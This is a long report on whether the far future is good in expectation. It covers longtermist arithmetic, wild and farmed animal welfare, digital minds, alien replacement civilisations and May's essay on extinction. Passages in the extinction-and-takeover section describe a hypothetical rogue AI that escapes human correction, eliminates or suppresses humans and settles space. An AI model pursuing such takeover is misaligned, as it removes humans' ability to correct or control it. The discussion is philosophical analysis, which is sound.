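# Is the long-term future good by default? The dispute over human survival, rogue AI and animals

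## The premise that survival is good, and what rests on it

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main, or the main, reason for choosing what to do now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it as a call to take seriously effects thousands or even millions of years away. Longtermists have given much of their attention to threats that could end humanity, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Extinction would kill everyone alive, but longtermists usually consider it a greater loss that all the people who would have lived later never will.

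That reckoning depends on what those later lives would be like and what else would happen around them. It needs what this report calls the positive-future premise, that the long-term future is better in expectation if humans survive and keep control than if they do not. "In expectation" refers to expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of a future worth +10 and a 40% chance of one worth −5 average out to +4. The premise therefore allows for bad futures, as long as the average with humans in charge is higher than the average without them.

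### Where the classic arguments use it

The best-known early statement comes from Bostrom (2003). In *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated how many lives humanity forgoes while it delays settling space. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10¹³ stars, that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these assumptions, about 10³⁸ simulated human lives are forgone for every century of delay. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, he estimated more than ten trillion lives forgone for every second of delay.

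Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. By an existential risk he meant one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay lasts for decades at most, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He was writing mainly for utilitarians who hold the total view, on which an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, so adding a happy life makes the world better. He argued that, for them, the goal of maximising expected welfare can be simplified to minimising existential risk.

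The argument works only if the extra lives are good. Bostrom addressed this condition in three sentences. He assumed that the lives would be worthwhile and called the assumption weak, in the sense of undemanding, because people commonly suppose that most human lives are already worth living, and because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. Even if it could, it might not do so, and Bostrom did not discuss beings other than humans in that passage.

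In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) measured the future in years rather than people. He gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it got that far, at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion. Multiplying these gives 10 billion expected years. He then valued the future by scoring how well each century goes and adding up the scores. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries. Leaving aside knock-on effects, he judged this at least 100 times better than making the present century go twice as well.

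Beckstead defended four assumptions that permit this kind of addition:

- The value of one period does not depend on what happens in the others.
- A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- The date of a period makes no difference to its value.
- A gamble is worth its expected value.

A pessimist could grant all four. The optimism comes from a further assumption, which Beckstead mentions in passing, that future centuries will go at least as well as the current one. He was inclined to expect them to go much better, provided that our descendants keep a decent portion of the good in our values. But if the average century were worth −1, the same sum over 100 million centuries would be −100 million, and the one-in-a-million reduction in risk would add an expected hundred centuries of net misery.

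Greaves and MacAskill give the most explicit version of the premise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), where they argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They assume that "on average people have lives of significantly positive welfare". If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, their most cautious figure, then cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ people, it is worth as much as saving 10¹⁶ lives. They estimate that $100 spent on anti-malarial bednets saves about 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on health systems that could stop a pandemic adds 200 million future beings on the main estimate and 0.02 on the cautious one. They set farmed animals aside in a footnote to avoid weighing one species against another.

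*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses its title as a name for ignorance about whether the far future is good or bad on balance. It argues that these philosophers need two claims, that the future's value is large and that it is positive, and objects that they argue for the first but mostly assume the second. The objection is fair about how much less argument the second claim gets, but less fair if it implies that the assumption was hidden, since Bostrom in 2003 and Beckstead both stated it in writing.

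Some reasons for preventing extinction do not depend on the premise that survival is good. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom considered someone who holds this view and doubts that anyone now alive will live to see space settled. Sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion or so people alive when he wrote, a loss he placed in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. That is ample reason to prevent extinction, but not to put preventing it ahead of everything else. To justify that priority, longtermists need the future to be both huge and good.

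### Only the difference counts

The arithmetic is short, and *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, a forum post, sets it out. Let p be the chance that humanity survives, V_survive the expected value of the future if it does, and V_extinct the expected value if it does not. Then:

EV = p × V_survive + (1 − p) × V_extinct

Now suppose that some project cuts the chance of extinction by d and leaves the two values alone. The chance of survival rises to p + d, the chance of extinction falls to 1 − p − d, and subtracting the old total from the new one leaves:

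change in EV = d × (V_survive − V_extinct)

The original probability p has dropped out, and so has any question of whether the future is good or bad taken by itself.

Someone who is certain that the future will be bad can still have reason to want humans in it. For example, a world run by humans might be worth −10, with a great deal of cruelty in it, while a world without them might be worth −30, because wild animals would go on suffering for hundreds of millions of years with nobody ever able to help. The difference is −10 − (−30) = +20, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 0.2 in expected value.

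Conversely, cutting extinction risk can lower expected value even when the human future would be good. Suppose humans will run a world worth +10, but if they died out, another species would evolve intelligence, treat its fellow creatures somewhat better, and produce a world worth +12. Human survival is then worth 2 less than extinction, so the same one-point cut in risk lowers expected value by 0.02. Both cases are artificial, but anyone who argues straight from "the future will be good" to "extinction would be bad" has left out the value of what would happen without humans.

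Bostrom, Beckstead, and Greaves and MacAskill in effect set V_extinct near zero. If nothing of moral weight happens after humans are gone, V_survive has the same sign as V_survive − V_extinct, so looking only at V_survive doesn't change the answer.

The assumption that the project "leaves the two values alone" also needs checking. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, points out that a world which needs rescuing from catastrophe is more likely to be uncoordinated, poorly directed or fragile. V_survive should therefore be the value of the futures that the project rescues, which may be worse than the average future in which humanity survives.

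Work on the quality of the future aims to raise V_survive, the value of the future if we survive, rather than p. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) model the expected value of the future as the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century multiplied by the value of the future if we do. For illustration, MacAskill puts the chance at 80% and the value at 10% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He is less sure that anyone knows how to improve surviving futures, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. If the value of surviving futures were negative instead of 10%, removing the risk would do harm.

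### Whose welfare enters the sum

Both values cover every being whose welfare matters, and humans may be a small minority of these.

Wild animal suffering is the pain and distress that animals in the wild experience from natural causes such as hunger, disease, parasites and predators. Many people find it hard to see this as a moral problem. In 2010 the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that eliminating predators would be desirable if this could be done without serious damage to ecosystems. Some philosophers thought this conclusion was absurd enough to refute the kind of theory they thought was behind it. Beckstead thought they were trusting their intuitions in the sort of vast and unfamiliar case where intuitions tend to fail. Wild animals would outlive us in many extinction scenarios, so their welfare belongs in both V_extinct and V_survive.

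Digital minds are computer systems that could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but Greaves and MacAskill note that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for them. They count these beings as part of "humanity" if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. They cite estimates that a civilisation spanning the Milky Way would contain 10³⁶ lives if all of them were biological and 10⁴⁵, a billion times as many, if digital life were possible. If those figures are even roughly right, whether V_survive is positive or negative depends almost entirely on how the digital minds fare.

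An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Even an unlikely outcome of this kind can make the expected value of survival negative. For example, if survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth +10 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −100, its expected value is 9 − 10 = −1, even though the future will very probably be good.

### Extinction and takeover

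So far, this report has used "extinction" for several different events. Human extinction means that no humans or descendants of humans remain, including later species, post-humans and uploaded human minds. Total extinction means that no intelligent life originating on Earth remains, including AI. Human extinction would not be total if AI systems went on to build a civilisation, or if some line of apes evolved higher intelligence and built one. In an AI takeover, humans permanently lose control of the future to AI systems, whether or not anyone dies.

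A large asteroid could cause human extinction and leave no successor for a very long time. Greaves and MacAskill retell the classic scenario of AI takeover, in which a superintelligent system instead eliminates or permanently suppresses humans and then settles the stars, because more resources help with almost any goal, from building temples to making paperclips. The system would have use for a large workforce, which might consist almost entirely of AIs whose lives might matter morally. Humans might also survive a takeover. One commenter on *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), which introduced an online debate about extinction and the value of the future, put the chance that a takeover kills basically all humans within a century at about one in three.

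For takeover, then, the second term in the formula is the value of a world that AI systems run:

change in EV = d × (V_human rule − V_AI rule)

This is why most work on AI safety concerns who shapes the future rather than whether there is one. A rogue AI is a powerful system that humans cannot correct and that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Making such a system less likely to seize control mostly shifts probability from one populated future to another. In a talk on Bostrom's argument, Beckstead recommended treating AI as a matter of long-term path dependence and lock-in rather than as another global catastrophic risk. Other projects aim to improve the futures that humans run, or to make AI-run futures better in case they come about.

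Greaves and MacAskill argue that if the continuation of civilisation were bad in expectation, the case for asteroid defence would fail but the case for work on AI would still hold, because a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way and the work aims to make it better. This is correct, but it does not show that human control is the better trajectory, which takes a separate argument about what human and AI rulers would each do. Their headline figure, which equates $100 of AI-safety spending with saving a trillion lives, is less robust than this reasoning. It treats an AI catastrophe as at least as bad as losing every future life, and counting those lives as a loss again requires the premise that survival is good.

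Writers also differ in what they count as survival. MacAskill groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction and treats both as futures worth roughly zero. The organisers of the 2025 debate counted a world of conscious AIs leading good lives as survival, even if those AIs had killed every human. Beckstead's "humanity" includes any valuable successors we might have. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a scenario and still disagree about whether it counts as survival.

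Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz defend the premise that human survival is good. Some critics reject it because of how humans have treated other animals, and others because they give suffering far more weight than happiness. A third group holds that nobody can tell whether the good in the future would outweigh the bad. Matthew Barnett argues that a world under AI rule may be no worse in expectation than one under human rule.

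## The case that a future with humanity is good in expectation

Most longtermists assumed that the future would be good. In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to show it in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They wrote for readers who hold the total view or a similar one, and who want to act on the values they would have after long reflection rather than their current ones. If humanity ever settles other star systems, nearly everyone who ever lives will live there, so they treated the value of a future with humanity as the value of a future in which its descendants settle space. Their "future with humanity" includes futures in which an AI that humans built and then lost control of does the settling.

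They estimated that value in two ways. Scaling up today's world gave no clear answer, but considering what powerful agents will want gave a positive estimate. MacAskill relies on an argument much like the second in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

### Scaling up today's world

Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered a future in which today's civilisation spreads to other planets and takes its farms and wildlife along. They asked how many humans, farmed animals and wild animals there would be, how much the welfare of each should count, and whether their lives would be good.

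For each human alive there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. The two writers expected these ratios to fall, because people may stop farming animals and because wild populations have long been shrinking.

They judged the average human life to be good. In an American study that asked people during the day how they felt, the average answer was 65 out of 100, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. Neither figure is strong evidence. Miserable people may stay alive for their children's sake, or because they fear hell or a failed attempt. The Gallup World Poll, a common source for figures on life satisfaction, also leaves out people in institutions. They thought farmed animals' lives were probably bad, since 93% of them live on factory farms. They were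 unsure about wild animals' lives but leaned towards bad, because most small species produce many young that soon die painfully.

To compare beings as different as humans and beetles, they first weighted each one by its number of neurons, which gave the future a positive expected value. When they used the square root of that number instead, the expected value was negative.

Some round numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a human has 100 billion neurons and an insect has 100,000. On a straight count, one human weighs as much as a million insects, but with square roots one human weighs as much as a thousand. If the new planets have 100,000 insects for every human, the humans outweigh the insects by ten to one on the straight count, but the insects outweigh the humans by a hundred to one with square roots. If human lives are about as good as insect lives are bad, switching from the straight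 count to square roots turns the total from positive to negative.

The number of insects per human matters just as much. At today's ratio of at least 100 million to one, the insects in this example would outweigh the humans even if each individual were weighted by its number of neurons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had low confidence in several assumptions that could reverse their result again, among them this ratio, the moral weight of insects and the chance that humanity will one day improve wild animals' lives.

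Neither weighting follows from biology, and the model leaves out digital minds, which could outnumber all the beings it includes. It also extrapolates from 200 years of industrial history to a future that could last 500 million years on Earth alone. So it can't show whether the future would be good or bad overall. But it weakens the idea that more of the same would obviously be good, which Bostrom roughly assumed when he called it a weak assumption that the extra lives would be worthwhile.

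### What powerful agents will want

The second estimate starts from what future agents will want. They will probably have far more powerful tools than we do, so their preferences will largely determine what the world is like. Brauner and Grosse-Holz focused mainly on other-regarding preferences, which are preferences about the world that do not depend on any effect on the agent. Parents, for example, want their children to be happy even if they will never find out whether the children are.

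Future agents' preferences could be parallel to the ones we would have on reflection, so that they want what we would want. They could be orthogonal, so that future agents care about things we are indifferent to and are indifferent to the things we value. Or they could be anti-parallel, so that future agents seek out what we find terrible.

The central claim is that anti-parallel preferences, those directly opposed to ours, will be rare. Future agents who reflect on their values will have more time, more knowledge and better philosophy than we have, and their values seem likely to overlap somewhat with those we would reach on reflection. (Whether reflection brings people's values together is a separate dispute.) If they don't reflect, or if their values drift at random, they could end up with almost any values, and very few of those would be the exact opposite of ours. A badly designed AI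 that wants only to make paperclips, to use the stock example, might destroy everything we care about, but it would have no particular aversion to flourishing life.

The argument also depends on deliberate effort achieving more than accident does. A mind built to do a job will have whatever feelings suit the job, while a mind built to be happy can be as happy as its hardware allows. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that minds built for their experiences could be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing welfare, good or bad. They reasoned that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that goes to conscious experience, and only a small part of conscious experience is near its peak.

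Suppose a civilisation spends 10% of its resources on deliberately creating happy minds, 0.25% on deliberately creating miserable ones, and the rest on other projects that cause some suffering as a side effect. If each per cent spent on creating minds produces 100 units of happiness or suffering, and each per cent spent on the other projects produces one unit of suffering, the net result is 1,000 − 25 − 90, or about 885 units of happiness. The result is positive even though nearly 90% of the resources went to projects that produced only suffering.

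The result depends on that factor of 100. If deliberate effort were only five times as productive as accident, the same civilisation would come out at about −41. It would break even at a factor of about nine. If it spent 0.1% of its resources on happy minds, and proportionately less on miserable ones, it would need a factor of about a thousand to break even. So the optimist needs a decent share of the future to be kind and very good at creating happy minds, even if most of it is not kind.

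Brauner and Grosse-Holz pointed out that most people would prefer others to be happy if it required no sacrifice, while few want others to suffer in general. Societies ban hurting people but not helping them. If 5% of a population wanted to torment a powerless group and the other 95% objected, far fewer than 5% would do it, because the majority would outlaw it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz attributed most human-caused suffering to indifference or laziness rather than malice, but admitted that this is hard to quantify.

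MacAskill argues similarly in *What We Owe the Future* that people mostly use resources to get what they want for themselves or for others, which explains why good things happen. Bad outcomes, he says, are usually side effects of pursuing something else, and real malevolence exists but is rare. He adopts a version of the total view with a small positive threshold, so a new life adds value only if it is somewhat better than barely worth living. This threshold makes his conclusion slightly harder to establish.

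MacAskill expected the future to have positive value but to fall far short of its potential. *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay he co-wrote, says that in the book he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later revised that figure because of arguments in the essay. The essay also argues that, unless a mostly-great future is an easy target, we are unlikely to reach one if nobody arrives at an accurate enough ethical view or if nobody is motivated to promote what is good overall.

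One worry is that competition will eliminate altruism, because agents who spend resources on others might lose ground to agents who spend everything on growth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that selection over long periods favours patience rather than selfishness. A patient altruist will compete as hard as a selfish agent, because gaining power now will allow it to do more good later. But an AI that wants to make paperclips is just as patient, and a dictator with access to life extension might be too. Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to think that altruism could survive competition, but not that it would prevail.

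### Harm as a by-product, and as a threat

Almost nobody who built a factory farm wanted chickens to suffer, and slave owners mostly wanted cheap labour. In the terms above, these motives were orthogonal, and they led to some of the worst things humans have done. Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave both examples and conceded that harm of this kind might outweigh the good that people intend.

A critic with suffering-focused sympathies argued in a long 2021 reply that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress might have predicted no great increase in human-caused suffering over the next century, and would have been badly wrong. Factory farming may end, but another practice could do the same kind of damage to some other group. Digital minds are an obvious candidate because humans find it even harder to sympathize with them than with animals.

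The critic also calculated that if there is just a one-in-a-million chance that people will spread wild animals to a million Earth-sized planets, or simulate them on that scale, the expected number of extra Earths full of wild animals is one. On a suffering-focused view, that remote possibility would cancel the benefit of removing all wild animal suffering on this planet.

People with kind motives can also do harm. Conservationists don't want animals to suffer, and people who worry about wild animal suffering don't object to ecosystems as such, yet the two groups may give opposite advice about saving a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered this more hopeful than outright opposition, because neither group wants what the other hates. As long as someone represents the animals' interests, the groups could compromise, perhaps by keeping the ecosystem and using biotechnology to reduce the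 suffering in it.

Much depends on beings without power. Future agents may create animals for food or to make planets habitable, and digital minds for work, experiments or entertainment. These beings could vastly outnumber the powerful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that if nobody cares about the welfare of powerless beings, the effects on it will be random and average out to zero. Evolution may have made animals' suffering more intense than their pleasure, because one injury can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can add as many, but designed minds would not have to share that imbalance.

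One reader of the essay doubted that indifference would average out to zero, and brought up chickens again. Breeding and housing chickens for output has brought chronic pain, disease and severe confinement, and their wild ancestors plausibly live better. Something similar could happen to digital minds if developers select them for performance and then reuse them in harsher conditions. Brauner replied that life in those conditions might still be good overall, and that we know very little about how anyone will make or use such minds. He is right that we know little, but indifference has not averaged out to zero in livestock farming, which is the closest large-scale precedent we have.

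The essay also argues that even a little concern for such beings could prevent much of their suffering, because most of it could probably be avoided while keeping most of their productivity. Farmed animals again cast doubt on this argument. Most people say in surveys that they care about the welfare of farm animals, yet most farm animals live on factory farms. Indirect questioning, however, suggests that people care much less than they say. Even if the argument fails and the welfare of working minds is negative, the optimistic conclusion could still hold, because a modest number of minds built for happiness could outweigh that negative welfare, as in the example above.

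Threats are harder to dismiss, because they give an agent with no interest in suffering a reason to cause it deliberately. Suppose one group in the future cares strongly about the welfare of digital minds and its rival doesn't. The rival can threaten to create vast numbers of minds in agony unless it gets its way. This works only against people who care, so the altruism that optimists are counting on also makes this kind of blackmail possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mentioned blackmail in a note and expected it to use few resources, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone and agents who can settle space will presumably be good at making deals.

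The 2021 critic was less sure about the deals. Game theory offers several explanations of why rational parties fail to reach bargains that would benefit both. For example, each side may be unable to prove what it knows or to bind itself to a promise. Threats that are carried out produce suffering as efficiently as deliberate effort produces happiness. If the imaginary civilisation above spent 1% of its resources on carrying out threats, it would lose another 100 units, reducing its total from +885 to +785. For someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, the total was already slightly negative before any threats, and they would push it further below zero.

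The critic's other main objection was that good things may be more complicated than bad ones. Many longtermists think that a good future needs several ingredients, such as happiness, knowledge, freedom and friendship, and that happiness alone would leave it badly lacking. Such a future is hard to build and uses a lot of resources. Bad futures seem easier to produce, because intense physical pain is terrible on its own. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has a similar intuition that a world of intense mindless pleasure might be good but not very good, while a world of intense pain would be very bad.

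If that is right, the factor of 100 in the example should be much lower for good minds than for bad ones. But the objection is weaker for anyone who thinks simple pleasure cancels simple pain, even if such pleasure isn't the best kind of value. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter, can mostly ignore the objection.

The preference argument still favours the optimist on views that weigh happiness and suffering about equally, but it depends heavily on guesses about how much deliberate good there will be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz claimed only that settling space has positive value on a majority of welfarist views, which they described as a "not overwhelming majority". In a later reply to readers, Brauner said he had never given this argument much weight. He put more trust in the arguments about what humans might find in the universe, the other benefits of work against extinction,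 and who might take humanity's place.

### What would happen without humans

The universe may already contain suffering that nobody on Earth knows about. If so, humans might one day relieve it, and a future that looks bad to someone who cares only about preventing suffering could turn out to be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made an estimate, which they labelled "wild guesses".

They gave a 20% chance that further insight will show the universe is already full of things that matter morally. They supposed that altruists would then spend 25% of their resources on reducing what is bad. They also assumed that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic ends as on cruel ones, and that everything else those agents do will, on average, make things elsewhere in the universe neither better nor worse.

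Of the resources spent on altruism or cruelty, then, about 2.5% would create suffering and about 5% would relieve it (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.975 ≈ 0.05), so humanity would prevent about twice as much suffering as it caused.

The 2021 critic accepted the other numbers but thought 40 to 1 far too generous, and allowed 10 to 1 at most. Future agents might, for instance, try to help distant beings by multiplying them, and so increase suffering. At 10 to 1, cruelty takes 10% of the resources and relief only 4.5%, so humanity does more harm than good. The break-even ratio is about 20 to 1, and there is no evidence that could settle whether the actual ratio will be higher or lower. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows that even someone with no interest in creating happiness could want humans to survive.

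If humans went extinct, another species could evolve intelligence on Earth and settle space, or aliens could settle the region that humans would have taken. An AI that had wiped out humans could also settle space, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought would be worse than human settlement on nearly all moral views. They expected a replacement civilisation to be worse than ours by our standards, because the values we would hold after reflection probably depend in part on human culture and human brains.

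This consideration changes pessimists' views more than optimists'. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a replacement, the two writers' figure, and that the replacement would contain as much good and bad in total as the human future, but with half the ratio of good to bad. Without a replacement, extinction would be worth zero.

| Human future: good, bad, net | Replacement: net value | Value of extinction (30% of that) | Gain from human survival |
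|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, −20 | −50 | −15 | −5 |
| 60, 40, +20 | −14 | −4 | +24 |
| 80, 20, +60 | +33 | +10 | +50 |

A pessimist who thought survival would make things worse by 20 now thinks it would make them worse by only 5. The mild optimist becomes a little keener on survival, and the strong optimist a little less keen. Someone evenly split between pessimism and mild optimism should now favour preventing extinction more than before.

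The pessimist would change sides only if the replacement were more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as bad as the human future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz did not claim a gap of that size, and the critic saw no good evidence for one. Humans have encouragingly extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. There are no other technological species to compare them with. Several people who read a draft of the essay said they didn't expect their reflected values to depend on being human at all, which removes much of the reason to think a replacement would be worse.

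A new species that replaced us on Earth would also probably need millions of years to reach our level of technology. By then it could reach less of the universe, so it could do less good or harm there. Human survival would not necessarily keep other civilisations away, and if humans and another civilisation were both expanding, they could go to war when they met.

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché (2025) split the question about aliens into two hypotheses. The first is that civilisations will claim most resources in space whether or not humanity is among them. The second is that a human civilisation would do about as much good with a given amount of resources as any other would. If both were true, human extinction would reduce the value of the long-term future very little.

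In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché tested the first hypothesis using existing models of how often civilisations arise and how fast they spread. Riché's best estimate was that other civilisations would take 84% of the resources humanity would have taken, and a more conservative model gave 64%. Both figures depend on which of two decision theories is used.

Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Under it, the worlds that matter most are those where humanity is alone, because its descendants could settle the most space there, and any space they didn't settle would stay empty. The hypothesis is mostly false on this theory.

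Evidential decision theory also counts what an action is evidence for. If the universe is big enough, it may contain exact copies of us who face the same choice and decide it the same way, so our choice is evidence about theirs. Universes where civilisations are common contain more copies and so get more weight, and in them another civilisation would usually take the space that humanity left. The weight falls again in very crowded universes, since most people there, unlike us, would already have seen aliens. The 84% figure therefore applies only to those who accept this kind of reasoning about copies.

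Riché mentions that human extinction might only delay the settlement of space from Earth, which would matter on either theory. Earth may stay habitable for another one to two billion years, and another intelligent species could evolve in that time if life tends towards higher intelligence. But some resources may decay before that species reaches them.

The second hypothesis has less support. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* starts from what Riché calls the mediocrity principle, that without information that distinguishes human from alien civilisations, we should expect them to produce similar value. We know so little about how a species' early character affects its distant future that humans would have to be very unusual to justify any other expectation. One commenter objected that people have at least some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. Riché answered that the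 hypothesis is about how much value to expect, not how much anyone can influence it. That is correct, but the commenter's point is still a good reason to prefer a future that people can influence.

Riché provisionally assumed that others would recover 84% of the resources and use them 90% as well. If the human future is worth +10, extinction then leaves about +7.6 and survival adds 2.4, which cuts the value of preventing extinction by roughly three quarters. If the human future is worth −10, extinction leaves −7.6 and survival makes things worse by 2.4. Similar replacements therefore lower the stakes for optimists and pessimists without changing either side's view of whether survival is better than extinction. A pessimist would have reason to prefer survival only if the replacement were much worse than humanity, and an optimist would have reason to prefer extinction only if it were better.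 Even after a cut of three quarters, the value of preventing extinction is enormous on the estimates of Bostrom and others, but the cut matters a good deal when the alternative is work on improving the futures in which humans survive.

### What else the work achieves

The calculations so far assume that preventing extinction has no other effects. In practice, people try to prevent it by monitoring diseases, negotiating arms limits and keeping great powers from fighting, and most of the disasters these efforts prevent would not have killed everyone.

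A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that a disaster of that size could do lasting damage even if humanity recovered. Survivors might race to develop dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, in a poorer and more hostile world. They might also lose values that had been improving, and since nobody understands very well why those values improved, the improvement might not resume. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that the long-term benefit of averting such catastrophes is about half that of averting extinction. Christiano disagrees about the values, and thinks a rebuilt civilisation would recover most of its potential for good.

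Other estimates of the damage are higher. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out three models in which civilisation may collapse and recover many times before it reaches a good and stable state. The paper guesses that, on some plausible assumptions, a single catastrophe short of extinction would lose about as much expected value as extinction. This could happen through a vicious cycle in which each collapse leaves the survivors with less energy to rebuild.

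The size of the future population also matters. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* compares models of how birth rates change after a disaster. If natural resources limit the population, the survivors each have more resources and the population grows back to its previous limit. If cultural ideas about family size determine birth rates, a disaster that kills half of all people leaves the population permanently half as large as it would have been. In that case, preventing smaller catastrophes is as valuable as preventing extinction.

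These models are useful to optimists, who see a smaller or poorer future as a loss. They are less useful to people who expect the future to be bad, because those people would see halving it as an improvement. They can still accept the argument about values and conflict. If humans are going to settle space anyway, it is better on almost any view that they do so peacefully and with decent values than after a world war.

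Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expected efforts to prevent extinction to promote cooperation in general, because one reckless state or laboratory can endanger everyone, and preventing that takes agreements between countries. Better cooperation would make many other disasters less likely, including some of the worst ones that humanity would survive.

The 2021 critic agreed that cooperation is good but questioned how much of that benefit should be attributed to preventing extinction. Someone who wants more cooperation can usually do better by promoting it directly. Many longtermists also prioritize risks that could kill everyone, which are often not the risks most likely to cause a lesser catastrophe. Rogue AI is the clearest example, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz excluded it from this part of their argument. Preventing lesser catastrophes also makes it slightly more likely that humans will settle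 space, which is a drawback for anyone who expects settlement to go badly. The critic gave several reasons against trying to make extinction more likely, and recommended putting more effort into preventing s-risks and improving the future that humans will have if they survive.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz tested their case by imagining the least sympathetic reader they could. This reader cares far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, doesn't expect to change their mind, and has values that most of humanity would reject even after reflection. They thought that targeted work against extinction from causes other than AI would look "somewhat unexciting or neutral" to such a reader, and that its value would depend almost entirely on its side effects. On many other consequentialist views, they claimed, the value was "robustly positive".

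## The case against trusting humanity with the future

Someone can doubt that human survival is good without holding unusual views about suffering. They might give happiness and suffering equal weight, and be glad that people exist, but conclude from how humans treat other animals that humans should not control more of the universe. The philosophers Todd May and David Benatar base their arguments on the harm that humans do now. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, asks what that harm implies about a future in space. The institute studies the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account.

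### The record with animals

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. That is almost eleven for every person alive. The total rose by about 1.85% that year, while the human population grew by 0.87%, so the number per person rose by about 1%. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* describes a continuous rise over 60 years, to 83 billion in 2022. The count leaves out the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

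Most of these animals are chickens. According to Sentient Media's *how many animals are killed for food every day*, the average person ate 2.86 kg of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2022, while pork rose from 7.97 kg to 13.89 kg and other meats barely changed. Beef and pork per person now seem to be levelling off and total slaughter is growing more slowly than it used to, which gives optimists some encouragement. But it takes many chickens to replace the meat of one cow, so a shift from beef to chicken raises the number of animals killed even if people eat no more meat.

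The FAO records fish by weight, so there is no official count. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives an estimate of 77 billion farmed fish killed each year, the midpoint of a Sentience Institute range, and mentions another estimate almost twice as high. These figures exclude wild-caught fish. Fish farm production overtook the wild catch by weight in 2013, and Faunalytics found it rising on every continent.

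The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of farmed land animals, about 23 billion at any one time, live on factory farms. Green Queen, a food news site, reported that the share is 94% when farmed fish are included. These shares are less certain than the slaughter counts, partly because living conditions are hard to summarize in a single number. Most people say in surveys that they care about farm animals, but this professed concern has had little effect on how farmers keep them, and if it is insincere, future reformers will have less public support to draw on.

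Optimists can reply that the record is very short, since the FAO's data on animal slaughter begin only in 1961. Someone who projected the Atlantic slave trade forward from its peak would have expected slavery to keep spreading. The reply is fair, but it counts equally against the progress that optimists cite, most of which happened in the last few centuries.

### May on extinction as a tragedy

In the *New York Times* essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, May (2018) tentatively suggested that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He meant tragedy in the theatrical sense, in which a character such as Oedipus or King Lear does a serious wrong but keeps the audience's sympathy as he falls. Humanity's wrong is the harm it does to other animals through climate change, habitat destruction and factory farming, and May saw no reason to expect any of these to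 diminish soon. He thought humans deserve sympathy because they bring reason, wonder, art and science into the world, all of which would disappear with them.

One objection is that nobody would be left to miss art and science. May answered that people take them up because they find them worthwhile, so the world would lose something good. He granted that this is a human judgement, but so is any answer to whether extinction would be a tragedy.

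May then asked how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare, and thought that even one would be too many. If a terrorist planted a bomb in the Louvre, few of us would seriously consider saving the art instead of several visitors. May argued that unless there is a profound moral gap between humans and other animals, the suffering humans cause far exceeds anything art and science could justify.

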